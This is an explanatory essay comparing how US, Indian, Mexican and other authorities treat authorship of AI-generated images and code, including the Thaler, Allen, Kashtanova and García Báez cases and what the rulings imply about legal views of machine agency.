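# How countries attribute AI outputs, and what this shows about legal views of machine agency

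## What does copyright law ask about an AI's output?

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights over a creative work, such as a novel, a photograph, a song or a computer program. The holder can stop others from copying, publishing or adapting the work, usually until decades after the author's death. Legislators wrote these rules with human makers in mind. Generative AI systems learn statistical patterns from large bodies of existing material and then produce new text, images, sound or code. They have raised a question that older cases seldom had to face, which is how the law should treat a picture when a program, rather than a person, determined how it looks.

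Countries disagree about who, if anyone, is the author of an AI's output. Authorities in the United States deny copyright to AI-generated pictures. The United Kingdom and India have statutes that assign a legal author to computer-generated works. Mexico's Supreme Court has reserved authorship for human beings, and some Chinese courts have protected AI images as the work of the person who used the system. None of the leading decisions recognizes the machine as an author.

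### Four questions about one picture

Suppose Maya types "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting" into an image generator. Many such programs start from random visual noise and refine it in steps until it fits the words. Maya's words set the subject and style, while the program determines where the lighthouse stands, how the waves break and what colour the sky is. A second run with the same words would normally give a different picture. Maya posts the result online, and a company she has never heard of prints it on mugs.

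Can Maya stop the company? That depends on questions that people often run together:

1. Does copyright protect the picture at all?
2. Who is its author?
3. Who owns the copyright?
4. Can the image generator be a legal person, meaning something that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties?

Copyright protection depends mainly on originality, and the threshold is low. The work must originate with its maker rather than be copied, and many countries also require a little creativity. Novelty and artistic merit don't matter. The exact test varies, and AI exposes an ambiguity in it. An official could judge Maya's picture by whether its arrangement of shapes and colours is copied or trivial, or by whether a person's creative choices produced that arrangement. A hand-painted lighthouse would pass both tests, but Maya's might pass only the first.

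In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office looked for the person's choices and concluded that, with the systems then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the expression. On that view, Maya's picture is AI-generated because the system determined the expression. If she had painted the lighthouse herself and used AI only to clean up the scan, the work would be AI-assisted, and the Office does not withhold protection because someone used AI as an aid. A work without copyright is in the public domain, so anyone may use it without permission or payment. If Maya's picture is in the public domain, she cannot stop the mug company from using it, and the company gets no exclusive right in it either.

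A work's author is the person the law attributes it to, usually because that person made it. But a statute can also contain an attribution rule, which names an author by role, whether or not that person shaped the expression. Indian law treats a film's producer as its author (Copyright Office, Government of India, *Copyright Office Order*, 2026), although directors, writers and camera crews shape much of what the audience sees. A similar rule could make Maya the author of the lighthouse without proof that she composed it.

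Copyright usually belongs first to the author, who often sells it, but an employer may own it from the outset. US law treats the employer as the author of a work made for hire, while Indian law treats the employee as the author but in most cases makes the employer the first owner. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright protected books written by married women in nineteenth-century America, even though the law barred those women from owning the copyrights. The generator's terms of service may assign Maya whatever rights exist in the picture, but a contract cannot create a copyright that the law does not recognise.

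Moral rights, which are separate from ownership, let authors insist on credit and object to distortions of their work, in many countries even after a sale. The copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg observes that most national laws guarantee the right to credit, but US law barely recognises it. These rights protect a person's link to a work, so they are hard to apply to a program.

Registration puts a copyright claim on a public record but does not create the copyright, which in the United States arises as soon as the author creates the work. American authors generally must still register before they can sue. Some of the best-known AI disputes began when a registration official checked whom the form named as author.

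The law can treat non-humans as persons, which lawyers call juristic persons. Companies are juristic persons, and Indian law treats a Hindu idol as one for limited purposes. A court can protect Maya's picture, or refuse to, without ruling on the generator's personhood, because it can regard the generator as a tool in both cases. Personhood becomes important when someone proposes the machine itself as the author, because an author ordinarily becomes the first owner of the copyright, and an owner must be able to own things.

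International law does not settle who counts as an author. The *Berne Convention*, the main copyright treaty, requires its more than 180 member countries to protect works for the benefit of "the author and his successors in title", but it does not define "author". Some of its provisions are hard to apply to a non-human author, such as the minimum term for most works, which is the author's life plus fifty years. Still, without a definition, countries have been able to either require a human creator or name a legal author for a work that no human composed.

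### Three senses of machine agency

Disputes like Maya's can lead people to talk about machine agency, the idea that a machine acts in its own right. They may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the machine is autonomous, meaning it works without step-by-step human direction. Maya's generator has considerable autonomy, since nobody told it where to put the lighthouse. A bolder claim is that the machine has intentions, so that it meant the sea to look threatening. A different kind of claim is that the machine has legal capacity, meaning it can have rights and duties, and so could own the picture or answer for it in court.

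Autonomy, intention and legal capacity do not always occur together. A cat can intend to catch a mouse but cannot own a house, while a company can own houses but has no mind beyond those of the people who run it. A court could therefore consistently find that the generator determined every visible detail of Maya's lighthouse, but that the program meant nothing by it and can own nothing. The D.C. Circuit treated an image as autonomously generated by a machine, yet wrote that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". The Indian registrar of copyrights accepted that a system had worked autonomously but denied that it was a person.

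A finding that an AI system acted autonomously does not determine who wins a copyright case. On the same facts, one court may refuse protection because no human made the creative choices, while another may look for a human whom the statute makes the author.

### Stephen Thaler and "A Recent Entrance to Paradise"

Both rulings concern the same picture and the same man, Stephen Thaler, an American physicist who runs Imagination Engines, a small AI company in the St Louis area. In the 1990s he developed what he calls the Creativity Machine, a pair of neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the brain) in which one network, disturbed by random noise, generates ideas and the other evaluates them. He named a later and much larger system DABUS, for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience". It links many networks into chains and strengthens the chains that reach important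 memories.

"A Recent Entrance to Paradise" shows the hazy mouth of a railway tunnel hung with purple flowers. The journalist Tomas Weber, in *The inventor who fell in love with his AI*, dates it to 2012. Thaler published it in 2016 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the website Urbasm, as part of a series he presented as the visions of a dying artificial brain. The system that made it is called the Creativity Machine in the US case and DABUS in the Indian case. Weber credits the title to DABUS, while the D.C. Circuit credits it to Thaler.

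The Indian order sets out Thaler's fullest account of how the system produced the picture. He supplied photographs he had taken, along with selected thesaurus entries, English sentences and short descriptions that tied words to images. The networks learned patterns in this material and associated the pictures with the words. The system then varied its own internal activity in a controlled way, producing many candidate combinations. Monitoring components picked out the promising ones, and the system reinforced any that passed a threshold. An output module turned the surviving combination into an image. Thaler typed no prompt and did not intervene during this process.

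Maya supplied one line of text to a system that other people had built, whereas Thaler built the system, chose its materials and took the photographs. On his own account, he put far more of himself into the tunnel image than Maya put into the lighthouse. Weber notes that the image resembles the dark tunnel Thaler remembers from a near-fatal poisoning at the age of two. Yet Thaler disclaims authorship. In an interview for IPWatchdog's *AI Inventorship* (2023), he called DABUS "the sole creator" of its concepts.

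Both copyright cases rely on Thaler's own description for evidence of autonomy and for what "autonomous" means, and that description is not entirely consistent. He told IPWatchdog that DABUS had "no training data per se", while the Indian order records a training stage that used his photographs and texts. The difference is partly in terminology, because he was denying that the system learns from paired inputs and correct answers, as he says ordinary networks do.

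The main reason Thaler and his lawyers give for not naming him as the picture's author is candour. They argued before the Indian registrar that a register with his name under "author" would wrongly suggest that he had created the image directly. Similarly, he told Weber that entering his own name on his patent applications would have been dishonest, even criminal. Another reason is fairness to human creators. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, a page from the legal campaign behind the test cases, concedes that a person who takes credit for an AI's work does the AI no wrong, but says it is unfair to other human inventors. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who leads the campaign, insisted in an early letter to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, that it was not about "granting machine rights, which would not make sense". He attached his article *The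 Artificial Inventor Project* (2019).

Thaler still claims the property for himself. On his US form he named the machine as author and himself as claimant, based on "ownership of the machine", according to a Copyright Office decision reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*. For patents, the campaign compares this claim to a farmer's ownership of a calf because he owns the cow.

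Thaler's legal argument requires only that DABUS be autonomous, but he believes much more than that. He told IPWatchdog that DABUS is driven by "its own subjective feelings", and told Weber that refusing to recognise machines as inventors is "speciesism". By the end of the Indian hearings, however, he had accepted that DABUS cannot own property or bear legal obligations. A ruling against him is poor evidence about machine sentience because his case did not require anyone to decide that question.

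The campaign began with patents. Thaler applied in 18 jurisdictions for patents on a food container and a flashing beacon, naming DABUS as the inventor. By March 2026, 13 of the 18 had refused, some with appeals pending, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's own count. South Africa, which checks the formalities of an application but not the merits of the invention, granted a patent that lists DABUS. Germany's highest civil court held that an AI-generated invention can be patented if a human is named as the inventor. Thaler has pursued copyright only in the United States and India, according to ThePrint's *If AI creates, who is the author?* (2026). The US case ended on 2 March 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Indian registrar rejected his application on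 31 August.

Unlike Thaler, most people who use AI claim the result for themselves. Companies that patent AI-assisted discoveries list their human scientists, according to R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know*. Even Ankit Sahni, who later became Thaler's lead lawyer in India, listed himself as co-author with his program when he registered an AI image there in 2020; the Copyright Office later issued a withdrawal notice. An official can often settle a claim like Maya's by weighing what the human did, without ruling on the machine. Thaler prevented this by insisting that the machine was the only author, so his cases test machine authorship unusually directly but are a poor guide to how much an ordinary user must contribute.

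The United States and India treated Thaler's applications differently. The US authorities accepted his account and found no human author. The Indian registrar, given much the same account, found that Thaler himself was the author, although he had declined at a hearing to replace DABUS's name with his own. Mexico, China and the United Kingdom take different approaches again. Do different rules on outputs show that countries view machines differently?

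## Why do United States courts refuse to call a machine an author?

On 19 May 2019, Stephen Thaler asked the U.S. Copyright Office to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named the Creativity Machine as its author and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused because a human being had not created the work. Nobody had to investigate how much Thaler had contributed, because he agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship". He disputed the rule that a work needs a human author.

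### From the Copyright Office to the Supreme Court

The refusal letter cited *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. As Bomboy recounts, a lithographic company argued that photographs were made by a machine and so had no human author. The Supreme Court disagreed because it found that the picture reflected the photographer's own invention. Thaler twice asked the Office to reconsider, arguing that opinions from "the Gilded Age" could not settle a question about computers and that a human-author rule was unconstitutional.

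He also claimed the copyright under the work-made-for-hire rule, arguing that the machine was in the position of his employee. The Office's Review Board, its last stage of appeal, answered that he and the machine had no contract.

Thaler then sued. On 18 August 2023 Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington upheld the refusal, in what Mello, Maerker and Willett (2023) describe as the first federal court ruling of its kind. Howell called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". The employment argument failed for the same reason, since an employer takes over an existing copyright and this picture never had one. Thaler also argued that he had instructed and directed the AI himself, but Howell declined to consider this because he had not raised it with the Office.

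A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington, affirmed the decision on 18 March 2025. According to Reed Smith's *DOJ files SCOTUS brief opposing Thaler's bid to overturn human-only creation*, the appeals court refused a rehearing in May 2025, Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court in October, and the government opposed the petition on 23 January 2026. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March.

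The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case left the lower rulings in place, as PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026) reported. The Court turns down most petitions without giving reasons, and a refusal is not a ruling on who was right. The D.C. Circuit's decision therefore binds the federal courts below it, but other appeals courts remain free to disagree, though none has so far. The Seventh Circuit had already held, in a case about a wildflower garden, that authors must be human, and the Ninth Circuit had rejected a copyright suit brought in the name of a monkey.

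### The argument from the Copyright Act

The Copyright Act of 1976 gives copyright to authors but does not define "author." Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the D.C. Circuit, looked for the word's meaning in the Act's other rules about authors and found seven signs that Congress meant human beings.

| Subject | The rule in the Act | Why a machine does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation | A machine cannot own property |
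| Term | Protection usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years | A machine has no lifespan in this sense |
| Inheritance | The author's widow, widower, children or grandchildren inherit the right to end an earlier transfer | A machine has no family |
| Transfer | The owner must sign a document | A machine has no signature, nor the legal capacity to give one |
| Nationality | Unpublished works qualify whatever the author's nationality or domicile | A machine has neither |
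| Joint works | The authors must intend to merge their contributions | A machine intends nothing |
| Machines | Congress mentions them only as things that people own, use and repair | The Act already has a place for machines, as tools |

Millett acknowledged that none of these provisions settles the matter alone. People without children or a fixed home write books, and nineteenth-century wives were authors even though they did not own their copyrights. Her argument is cumulative. If "author" included machines, the Act would provide for a machine's widow, nationality and state of mind, even though other sections use "machine" for something that authors operate.

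The copyright term is weaker evidence than the other provisions that an author must be human. Works made for hire have a fixed term of 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first, so Congress had already provided for authors, such as companies, that have no human lifespan. Millett answered that the fixed term also roughly tracks a human life.

Millett also relied on history. In 1966 the head of the Copyright Office told Congress that the crucial question about computer works would be whether the computer was merely an "assisting instrument". In 1973 the Office wrote into its manual that a work must owe its origin to a human agent. A commission that Congress set up in 1974 to study new technology concluded that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, was an "inert instrument" that contributed no authorship. Courts presume that when Congress re-enacts a word with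 a settled official meaning, it adopts that meaning. The commission published its final report in 1978, two years after the Act, but Millett took it as a record of what people understood at the time.

Thaler's best textual reply was that if a corporation can be an author, the word cannot mean only human beings. Millett pointed out that under the work-for-hire provision the employer is "considered the author", and that Congress did not write that the employer *is* the author. On her reading, a human being makes the work, and authorship then passes at once to whoever hired that person. This reading relies heavily on the word "considered", but the distinction behind it is sound, because the provision is a rule for attributing works. Millett held that it cannot apply until a person has made something.

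Thaler also warned that the rule would discourage people from building and using creative machines. Millett replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that people who create with AI's help can still get copyright. If the rule suppressed new work, Congress could change it.

### A reading of the statute, with a view of machines inside it

The court left several questions open, including whether the Constitution also requires a human author. The Constitution lets Congress protect the writings of "Authors", and the Copyright Office argued that this word, too, means human beings. Millett did not rule on that argument because the Act was enough to decide the case. If only the Act requires a human author, Congress could protect machine-made works with an ordinary law, but if the Constitution does too, Congress probably could not, at least under its copyright power.

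The appeals court also did not decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler himself the author. Howell had found that he gave up this claim, and the appeals judges thought the single sentence contesting her finding in his opening brief was not enough. They also declined to say how much AI involvement is too much when a human is named as the author.

Millett left open how the law should treat future machines. She accepted that people might one day build creative non-humans that do respond to incentives, and gave the android Data from *Star Trek* as an example. She wrote that Congress and the Copyright Office would have time to deal with such machines when they arrived.

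This makes the ruling look much more like a reading of a statute than a theory of machines. Millett's sentence saying that machines lack minds supports only one of the seven signs, and she cited no evidence for it. The result would stand without it. Even if everyone agreed with Thaler that his system has feelings and intentions, it would still have no heirs, no nationality and no property. Legal capacity would not make it an author either, since a company can own things and sign contracts, but on Millett's reasoning it still needs a human being to make the work. So a US court could find that a machine was a legal person, which a few states have passed laws to prevent, and still hold that it was not an author. The Federal Circuit reached a similar result in patent law more directly, holding in 2022 that an AI cannot be an inventor because it is not a natural person (Mayer Brown, 2026).

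The refusal rests partly on a view of machines, the one Congress held when it passed the Copyright Act in 1976. The judges in 2025 treated the computer as a tool because the Act does, even though everyone in the case accepted that the machine had worked autonomously.

Thaler objected that the courts had misread him. His lawyers told the appeals court that he had never fully conceded the point. He did not regard himself as the author in the sense of putting pen to paper, they said, but he was the human being from whom the work originated. Abbott took the same line in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The question he put to the Supreme Court was whether a work can have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", and it did not mention machine authors. This defence of Thaler's own application came late, since he had written the words on the form himself.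 But it matters for how people use the case, because *Thaler v. Perlmutter* establishes that a machine cannot be the author and leaves open whether the person who built or used the machine can be.

### Why prompts are not enough

People who name themselves as the author on a copyright registration form need to know how much they must contribute to the work. The U.S. Copyright Office addressed this question in its January 2025 report, after a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments. About half of the comments dealt with copyrightability, and the great majority of those agreed that existing law was adequate and that purely AI-generated material has no copyright. Commenters disagreed about works made partly by people and partly by AI.

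The Office relied on the old distinction between ideas and expression when it concluded that prompts alone give a user too little control. Copyright covers the particular words or shapes in which someone expresses an idea, and leaves the idea free for everyone to use. Someone who asks for a sad poem about the sea supplies an idea, and whoever chooses the words supplies the expression.

One of the Copyright Office's examples was a prompt for a cat in spectacles and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with further instructions on lighting and style. The image followed only some of these instructions. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office listed features that the prompt had not specified, namely the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression, the clothes under its robe, and the presence of a human hand.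 Revising the prompt does not help either. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, the Office compared this to "re-rolling" the dice, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them.

Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws a comparison with photography that is awkward for the Copyright Office. The Office's own manual gives the example of ten camera club members who photograph the Washington Monument on the same afternoon. The Office would register all their pictures, even though some are remarkably similar. A person who has worked for hours on a prompt may well have made more choices than someone who took one of those photographs. The Office's position survives the comparison only because it depends on whether a choice fixed something visible in the finished picture, not on the number of choices or the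 effort involved. A photographer's decision about where to stand fixes part of the picture, while "soft lighting" in a prompt leaves many kinds of lighting possible.

*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the Office's announcement, lists two other ways a user can become an author. The user can put in their own work, if it remains perceptible in the output, or creatively arrange or modify the output. Someone who draws a lighthouse by hand and asks an AI to colour it would keep copyright in the parts of the drawing that still show.

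### Three pictures

*Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova, who wrote the story and produced the pictures with Midjourney, an image generator. The Copyright Office first registered the whole book. After learning how Kashtanova had made the pictures, it issued a narrower registration in February 2023. This covered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the words and images, but did not cover the individual pictures. Someone could therefore copy the image from a single panel freely but could not reprint the comic.

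*A Single Piece of American Cheese* shows that a person can hold copyright in an arrangement of AI-generated material. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-software company Invoke, started with a generated picture and made about 35 changes to it, each time marking a region, having the software refill it, and choosing among the results. The Copyright Office at first refused to register the image, then did so on 30 January 2025, the day after it published its report. The registration covers Keirsey's selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI material, much as a collage artist can own a collage without owning the scraps.

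Jason Allen wanted more than that. His *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an opera scene with a Renaissance look, won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He applied to register it that September as sole author and did not mention AI, but the prize had made the news and the U.S. Copyright Office asked how he had made it. The account below comes from the Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its main brief in the lawsuit Allen later brought.

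Allen said he had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, but he would not disclose them. Each time, the system returned four images. He picked one, asked for variations, chose one of those, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The Office found that his retouching had added creative authorship and offered to register that part if he disclaimed the Midjourney image underneath. Applicants routinely disclaim older material in this way, for example when they register a translation or a song that samples another recording. Allen declined, and the Office refused the application.

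The Office's lawyers relied on cases about people who direct other people to explain why Allen's 624 prompts did not make him an author. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman had told programmers what her company's software should do, and the court held that she was not an author of the code. In *Andrien* (1991), a man had given a printer detailed instructions for a composite map, and the court held that he could be its author because the printer only had to transcribe. The cases differ in how much the other party had to invent. According to the Office, Allen resembled an art collector who turns down several attempts by a hired painter before accepting one.

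Its evidence for this came largely from Midjourney's documentation. Users who ask for a party with "no cake" will probably get a cake, and the system randomises any details they leave out. One prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers, each with a different shape, shade of green and pair of eyes.

Allen argues that luck has always had a place in art, that photographers have copyright in pictures that depend on a chance moment, and that copyright requires only a spark of creativity. The Office replied that it had never called the picture uncreative and that randomness does not itself rule out copyright. In its view, the randomness showed how little of the image could be traced to him. But because Allen kept his prompts secret, the Office could only infer his lack of control from Midjourney's manual and other people's pictures, which left a gap in its case.

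The Office also limited its argument to the technology of the time, using a footnote in the brief to exclude models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. In 2022, as far as the record shows, Allen's first 623 prompts had no effect on how Midjourney handled the 624th, and he could only accept or reject each image whole. A user who can tell a system to move a lamp and change nothing else is closer to the man with the map.

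The commission whose 1978 report helped to persuade the D.C. Circuit believed that a computer does only what someone directs it to do. If that were true of Midjourney, Allen would have a strong claim to be the author. The Copyright Office argues that he is not, because the system determined so much of the picture that he did not. US law thus relies on a 1970s view of computers as inert tools when it denies authorship to the machine, but denies it to the user because the tool is no longer inert. The two positions are compatible, since the court used the report only as evidence of what "author" meant in 1976. Together, though, they leave nobody able to claim most of a picture like Allen's.

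The federal court in Colorado has not resolved Allen's case, as far as the public trackers show. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* dates his motion for judgment without a trial to 25 August 2025, and recorded no ruling a year later. The latest entry in Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, from 20 January 2026, reports that the Office asked Judge William Martinez to uphold the refusal. A win for the Office might settle less than it seems to, because the Office argues that the judge should defer to its findings of fact and overturn them only if they lack substantial evidence.

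### Does AI-written software have copyright?

These decisions have led to a popular belief that AI works have no copyright. Andrés Guadamuz, a copyright scholar who writes the blog TechnoLlama, argues in *AI has no copyright?* (2026) that this overstates the law. He had seen people on social media announce that they would copy popular AI videos because nobody owned them. He suspects that many of the characters in those videos would qualify for copyright, since their makers designed them by traditional methods and used AI only to animate them.

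The Office's registration figures support his general point. It had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025, and a year later it told the Colorado court that it had registered thousands of works created using AI. The copyright in each work covers what a person contributed.

Guadamuz's main example is software. Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman put his company's share at roughly 80%. Guadamuz argues that if the slogan were right, much of the code in one of the world's most profitable industries would be in the public domain. Software companies rely on copyright when they license their products and value or buy one another. Open-source projects rely on it too, because their licences attach conditions to copying that only a copyright holder can impose. He sees three possibilities: a great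 deal of software has no protection, the law has to change, or existing rules can accommodate AI-written code. He leans towards the last.

The percentages do not measure how much of this code lacks a human author. A programmer may write a detailed specification, reject half of what comes back, rewrite some of the rest and decide how hundreds of files fit together. Under the Office's approach, those edits and a creative arrangement of the files could qualify for protection even if many individual functions did not, just as Kashtanova kept protection for her comic but not for its pictures. An answer that would be expensive for an industry may still be correct in law.

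The hard case is "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and accepts what the AI writes. *S.O.S. v. Payday* was also a software case, and the woman who lost it had done much the same thing with human programmers. On that precedent, the vibe coder looks like a customer. But the programmers in *S.O.S.* were people who could be authors, so somebody owned the code. When an AI writes the code instead, current US law may leave it with no owner.

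Guadamuz adds that the cases behind the slogan (*Zarya*, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* and *Thaler*) all come from the United States, but software companies sell the same code worldwide.

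## Why did Mexico's Supreme Court reserve authorship for human beings?

Mexico's Federal Copyright Law defines "author", whereas American judges had to work out what the word means. Under Article 12, the author is "the natural person who has created a literary and artistic work", and a natural person is a human being rather than a company. That definition was enough to defeat a man who asked for rights on a machine's behalf. But he also argued that the definition was unconstitutional, so in 2025 the Supreme Court had to explain why authors should be human.

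### Gerald García Báez's avatar

García Báez, a businessman, wanted a digital likeness of himself to use in virtual-reality forums. He gave photographs of himself and some instructions to Leonardo, an AI image generator, and on 7 November 2023 he applied to register the result with INDAUTOR, Mexico's copyright institute. The form named him as the author. INDAUTOR asked how much of the picture was his creative work and how much was the AI's. He replied that, ethically, he should say Leonardo had created it. He asked for moral rights for Leonardo and economic rights for himself, so that he could use the avatar commercially. The copyright lawyer Cedillo Molina, in *Derecho de Autor e Inteligencia Artificial en México*, calls this request contradictory.

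Like Thaler, García Báez credited the machine with the work and claimed ownership of it for himself. But he also explicitly asked for rights for machines, which Thaler's campaign said it was not seeking.

INDAUTOR refused on 28 February 2024, and a specialised chamber of the Federal Court of Administrative Justice upheld the refusal on 30 August. García Báez then brought an amparo, a proceeding in which a person asks federal judges to protect them from official acts or laws that violate constitutional or human rights. At his request, the Supreme Court's Second Chamber took over the case, and Justice Lenia Batres Guadarrama drafted the judgment.

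The Chamber's four justices unanimously approved the judgment on 2 July 2025, in a single vote with four other cases. The Supreme Court's official transcript, *Sesión pública ordinaria de la Segunda Sala* (SCJN, 2025), contains no debate about it, though the justices discussed some of their cases in private. The court published the final judgment on 28 August.

Much of the commentary relies on Batres's draft, the SCJN's *Amparo Directo 6/2025* (2025), which circulated before the vote. Cedillo Molina's summary of the final judgment has the same five headings and the same answer under each, so the draft is a good guide to the reasoning. The exception is a passage about the public domain, which probably does not appear in the final judgment.

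### Authorship as a human right

Batres began with the statute, which requires a human author (Article 12) and an original work (Article 3). Leonardo is not human, and Batres did not consider the avatar original without a human creator.

García Báez had argued that Article 12 discriminates against machines by ignoring their creativity. Because he was challenging the rule itself, Batres had to justify it, and she reasoned that an author's right to protection is a human right. INDAUTOR had already pointed to Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects everyone's moral and material interests in the works they author. Batres added a report to the UN Human Rights Council by Farida Shaheed, its special rapporteur on cultural rights, who described this right as belonging to the human authors whose "creative vision" shaped the work. She also cited an Inter-American Court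 ruling that a person's intellectual creations are part of their property.

Neither source is about machines. The passage Batres quoted from Shaheed concerns artists who have less legal knowledge and bargaining power than their publishers. The Mexican precedent Batres relied on most, a 2021 decision of the court's First Chamber, concerned a company that claimed to be co-author of a work. The chamber held that only natural persons can perform a creative act, so limiting authorship to them was "objective and reasonable".

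Batres applied that holding to AI. Companies are legal persons in Mexico but cannot be authors, so giving Leonardo legal personality would not make it an author either. Mexican law is stricter on this point than the US work-for-hire rule.

The request to divide the rights failed too. Under Article 18, only the author can hold the moral rights, and the author can never give them up. The author can transfer the economic rights, but Leonardo was not an author, so it had none to transfer to García Báez.

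### What the justices thought AI was

Batres compared animal, human and artificial intelligence to explain why a machine cannot create an original work. Drawing on an article in a Spanish bioethics journal, she said an animal responds to heat as a stimulus, while a human being grasps it as something real whose nature is still to be determined. On this account, AI processes quantities by algorithm and only simulates reasoning. She then cited four kinds of machine learning from a popular book published in 2018, and concluded that AI carries out tasks people assign to it, without experience, perception or feelings, and without knowing what it has made or why.

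Unlike Millett's brief remark that machines lack minds, this denial that the machine has intentions is part of the main argument. In the draft, Batres also denies that AI has enough autonomy to create original works. The administrative court had accepted that Leonardo generated the avatar, so Batres evidently meant more by autonomy than working without step-by-step direction. *Comentario a la sentencia dictada en el Amparo Directo 6/2025* (Hooper, Pliego and Guerrero, 2025) reports that the final judgment includes the analysis of machine learning and the conclusion that AI recombines existing data and so lacks real creative autonomy.

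The draft gives little evidence for so broad a conclusion. It describes four kinds of learning used to train AI systems, but does not explain how an image generator turns photographs and instructions into a picture. Recombining existing material cannot by itself distinguish AI from human artists, who also learn from earlier work. Batres's argument therefore depends on experience and feeling. She wrote, without giving evidence, that even if an AI one day acquired some sort of consciousness, it could not express feelings in a work, because that belongs to humanity. Millett, by contrast, left the question of future machines to Congress.

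### Equality, trade and the Berne Convention

Batres rejected the equality argument on two grounds. She relied first on the First Chamber's finding that the human-author rule is reasonable. Her second ground was that equality law does not apply here, because it compares people or groups in similar positions and removes the obstacles that keep some of them from exercising their rights. She wrote that a human being and an AI have different origins and that their creativity has different sources. Cedillo Molina's summary of the final judgment gives the second ground more prominence.

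García Báez might have done better to ask why a photographer who operates a camera can be an author but someone who operates an image generator cannot. The justices could not have dismissed that comparison by pointing out that humans and machines differ, because both operators are human. But he had already told INDAUTOR that Leonardo made the creative decisions, and he argued for the rights of "synthetic" entities.

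He also relied on the constitutional principle that judges should read human-rights rules in the way that protects people most. Hooper and colleagues report that the justices refused to extend authorship beyond human beings on this basis, since doing so would exceed judges' constitutional powers.

For the trade argument, García Báez cited the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement's aims of promoting innovation and sharing technology, and a clause that allows each country to give more protection than the treaty requires. Batres replied that the agreement lets each country apply its own copyright system and has no rules on registering AI works. Her answer is sound, because the clause permits extra protection but does not require it.

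The Berne Convention was harder because it does not define an author, so García Báez could argue that it does not exclude AI. Batres answered that the treaty bases the length of protection on the author's life and refers to authors' nationality. She reasoned that only human beings live, die and have a nationality in this sense, so the treaty implies a human author. This is a fair reading of how the drafters pictured authors, but it does not show that the treaty forbids countries to protect anything else. Batres did not need to show that, because García Báez had to show that the treaty requires Mexico to recognise AI authors, and it does not.

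He had also cited South Africa and Australia, where DABUS had been recognised as an inventor. Batres responded by citing the UK Supreme Court's rejection of DABUS and Howell's ruling in the United States, and held that foreign decisions do not govern a Mexican registration.

### Could Mexico's legislature change the rule?

Legislators can usually override a court's reading of a statute by rewriting the statute. But if Mexico's constitution and human-rights treaties reserve authorship for human beings, judges could strike down a new law that named Leonardo as an author, and legislators might have to amend the constitution first. The US courts left open whether the US Constitution also reserves authorship for human beings.

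Parts of the draft support this stronger reading. Batres wrote that a synthetic entity cannot be recognised as an author because the right is human by nature and incompatible with AI. Hooper and colleagues add that, on the court's reasoning, treating an AI as a rights holder would conflict with the idea of human dignity on which copyright rests.

The justices had to decide only the question García Báez raised, which was whether the legislature was allowed to limit authorship to human beings, and they held that it was. Finding one rule reasonable does not make every other rule unconstitutional. Similarly, guaranteeing a right to human beings does not mean that nobody else may have a similar one. Batres wrote that the right to benefit from new technology cannot justify suppressing human rights, but she did not identify any human author who would lose a right if the law recognised Leonardo.

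The obstacle is smaller still for a law that gives the machine no rights. Legislators could grant García Báez a limited economic right in his avatar without calling Leonardo an author. Cedillo Molina suggests that protecting AI outputs may need new mechanisms outside copyright, and writes that copyright will not protect them while the legislation stays as it is. Hooper and colleagues propose a reform to settle who owns works made with AI's help and when those works can be registered. These lawyers evidently think the legislature still has room to act. The human-rights ground would matter most if the legislature tried to make the machine an author or give it moral rights.

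### Did the court put AI outputs in the public domain?

Near the end of her draft, Batres wrote that the products of AI are in the public domain. She argued that AI depends on information that human creativity has already produced, so its output is an extension of humanity's creative capacity and should circulate freely. A subscription would buy better tools but not ownership of the results. Copyright could still protect the software itself.

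Valverde (2025), in *SCJN Declares AI-Generated Works Are Public Domain in Mexico*, reported this as the court's decision two days after the vote. The law firm Goodrich, Riquelme y Asociados did the same in Marcasur's *Are AI-Generated Works Public Domain in Mexico?*. FisherBroyles' *Draft Ruling from Mexico’s Supreme Court (SCJN) Declares AI‑Generated Works Ineligible* (2025), a client alert of 14 July, was more careful and described the text as a draft. Vega Guerrero, another law firm, had warned before the vote that the passage could seriously harm Mexico's AI industry.

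The passage probably did not make it into the final judgment. Neither Cedillo Molina nor Hooper and colleagues mention it, and it is missing from the findings listed in Basham's *Mexico’s Supreme Court Rules That Works Created by Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be* (2025). Specialists would be unlikely to overlook a holding that so obviously affects their clients.

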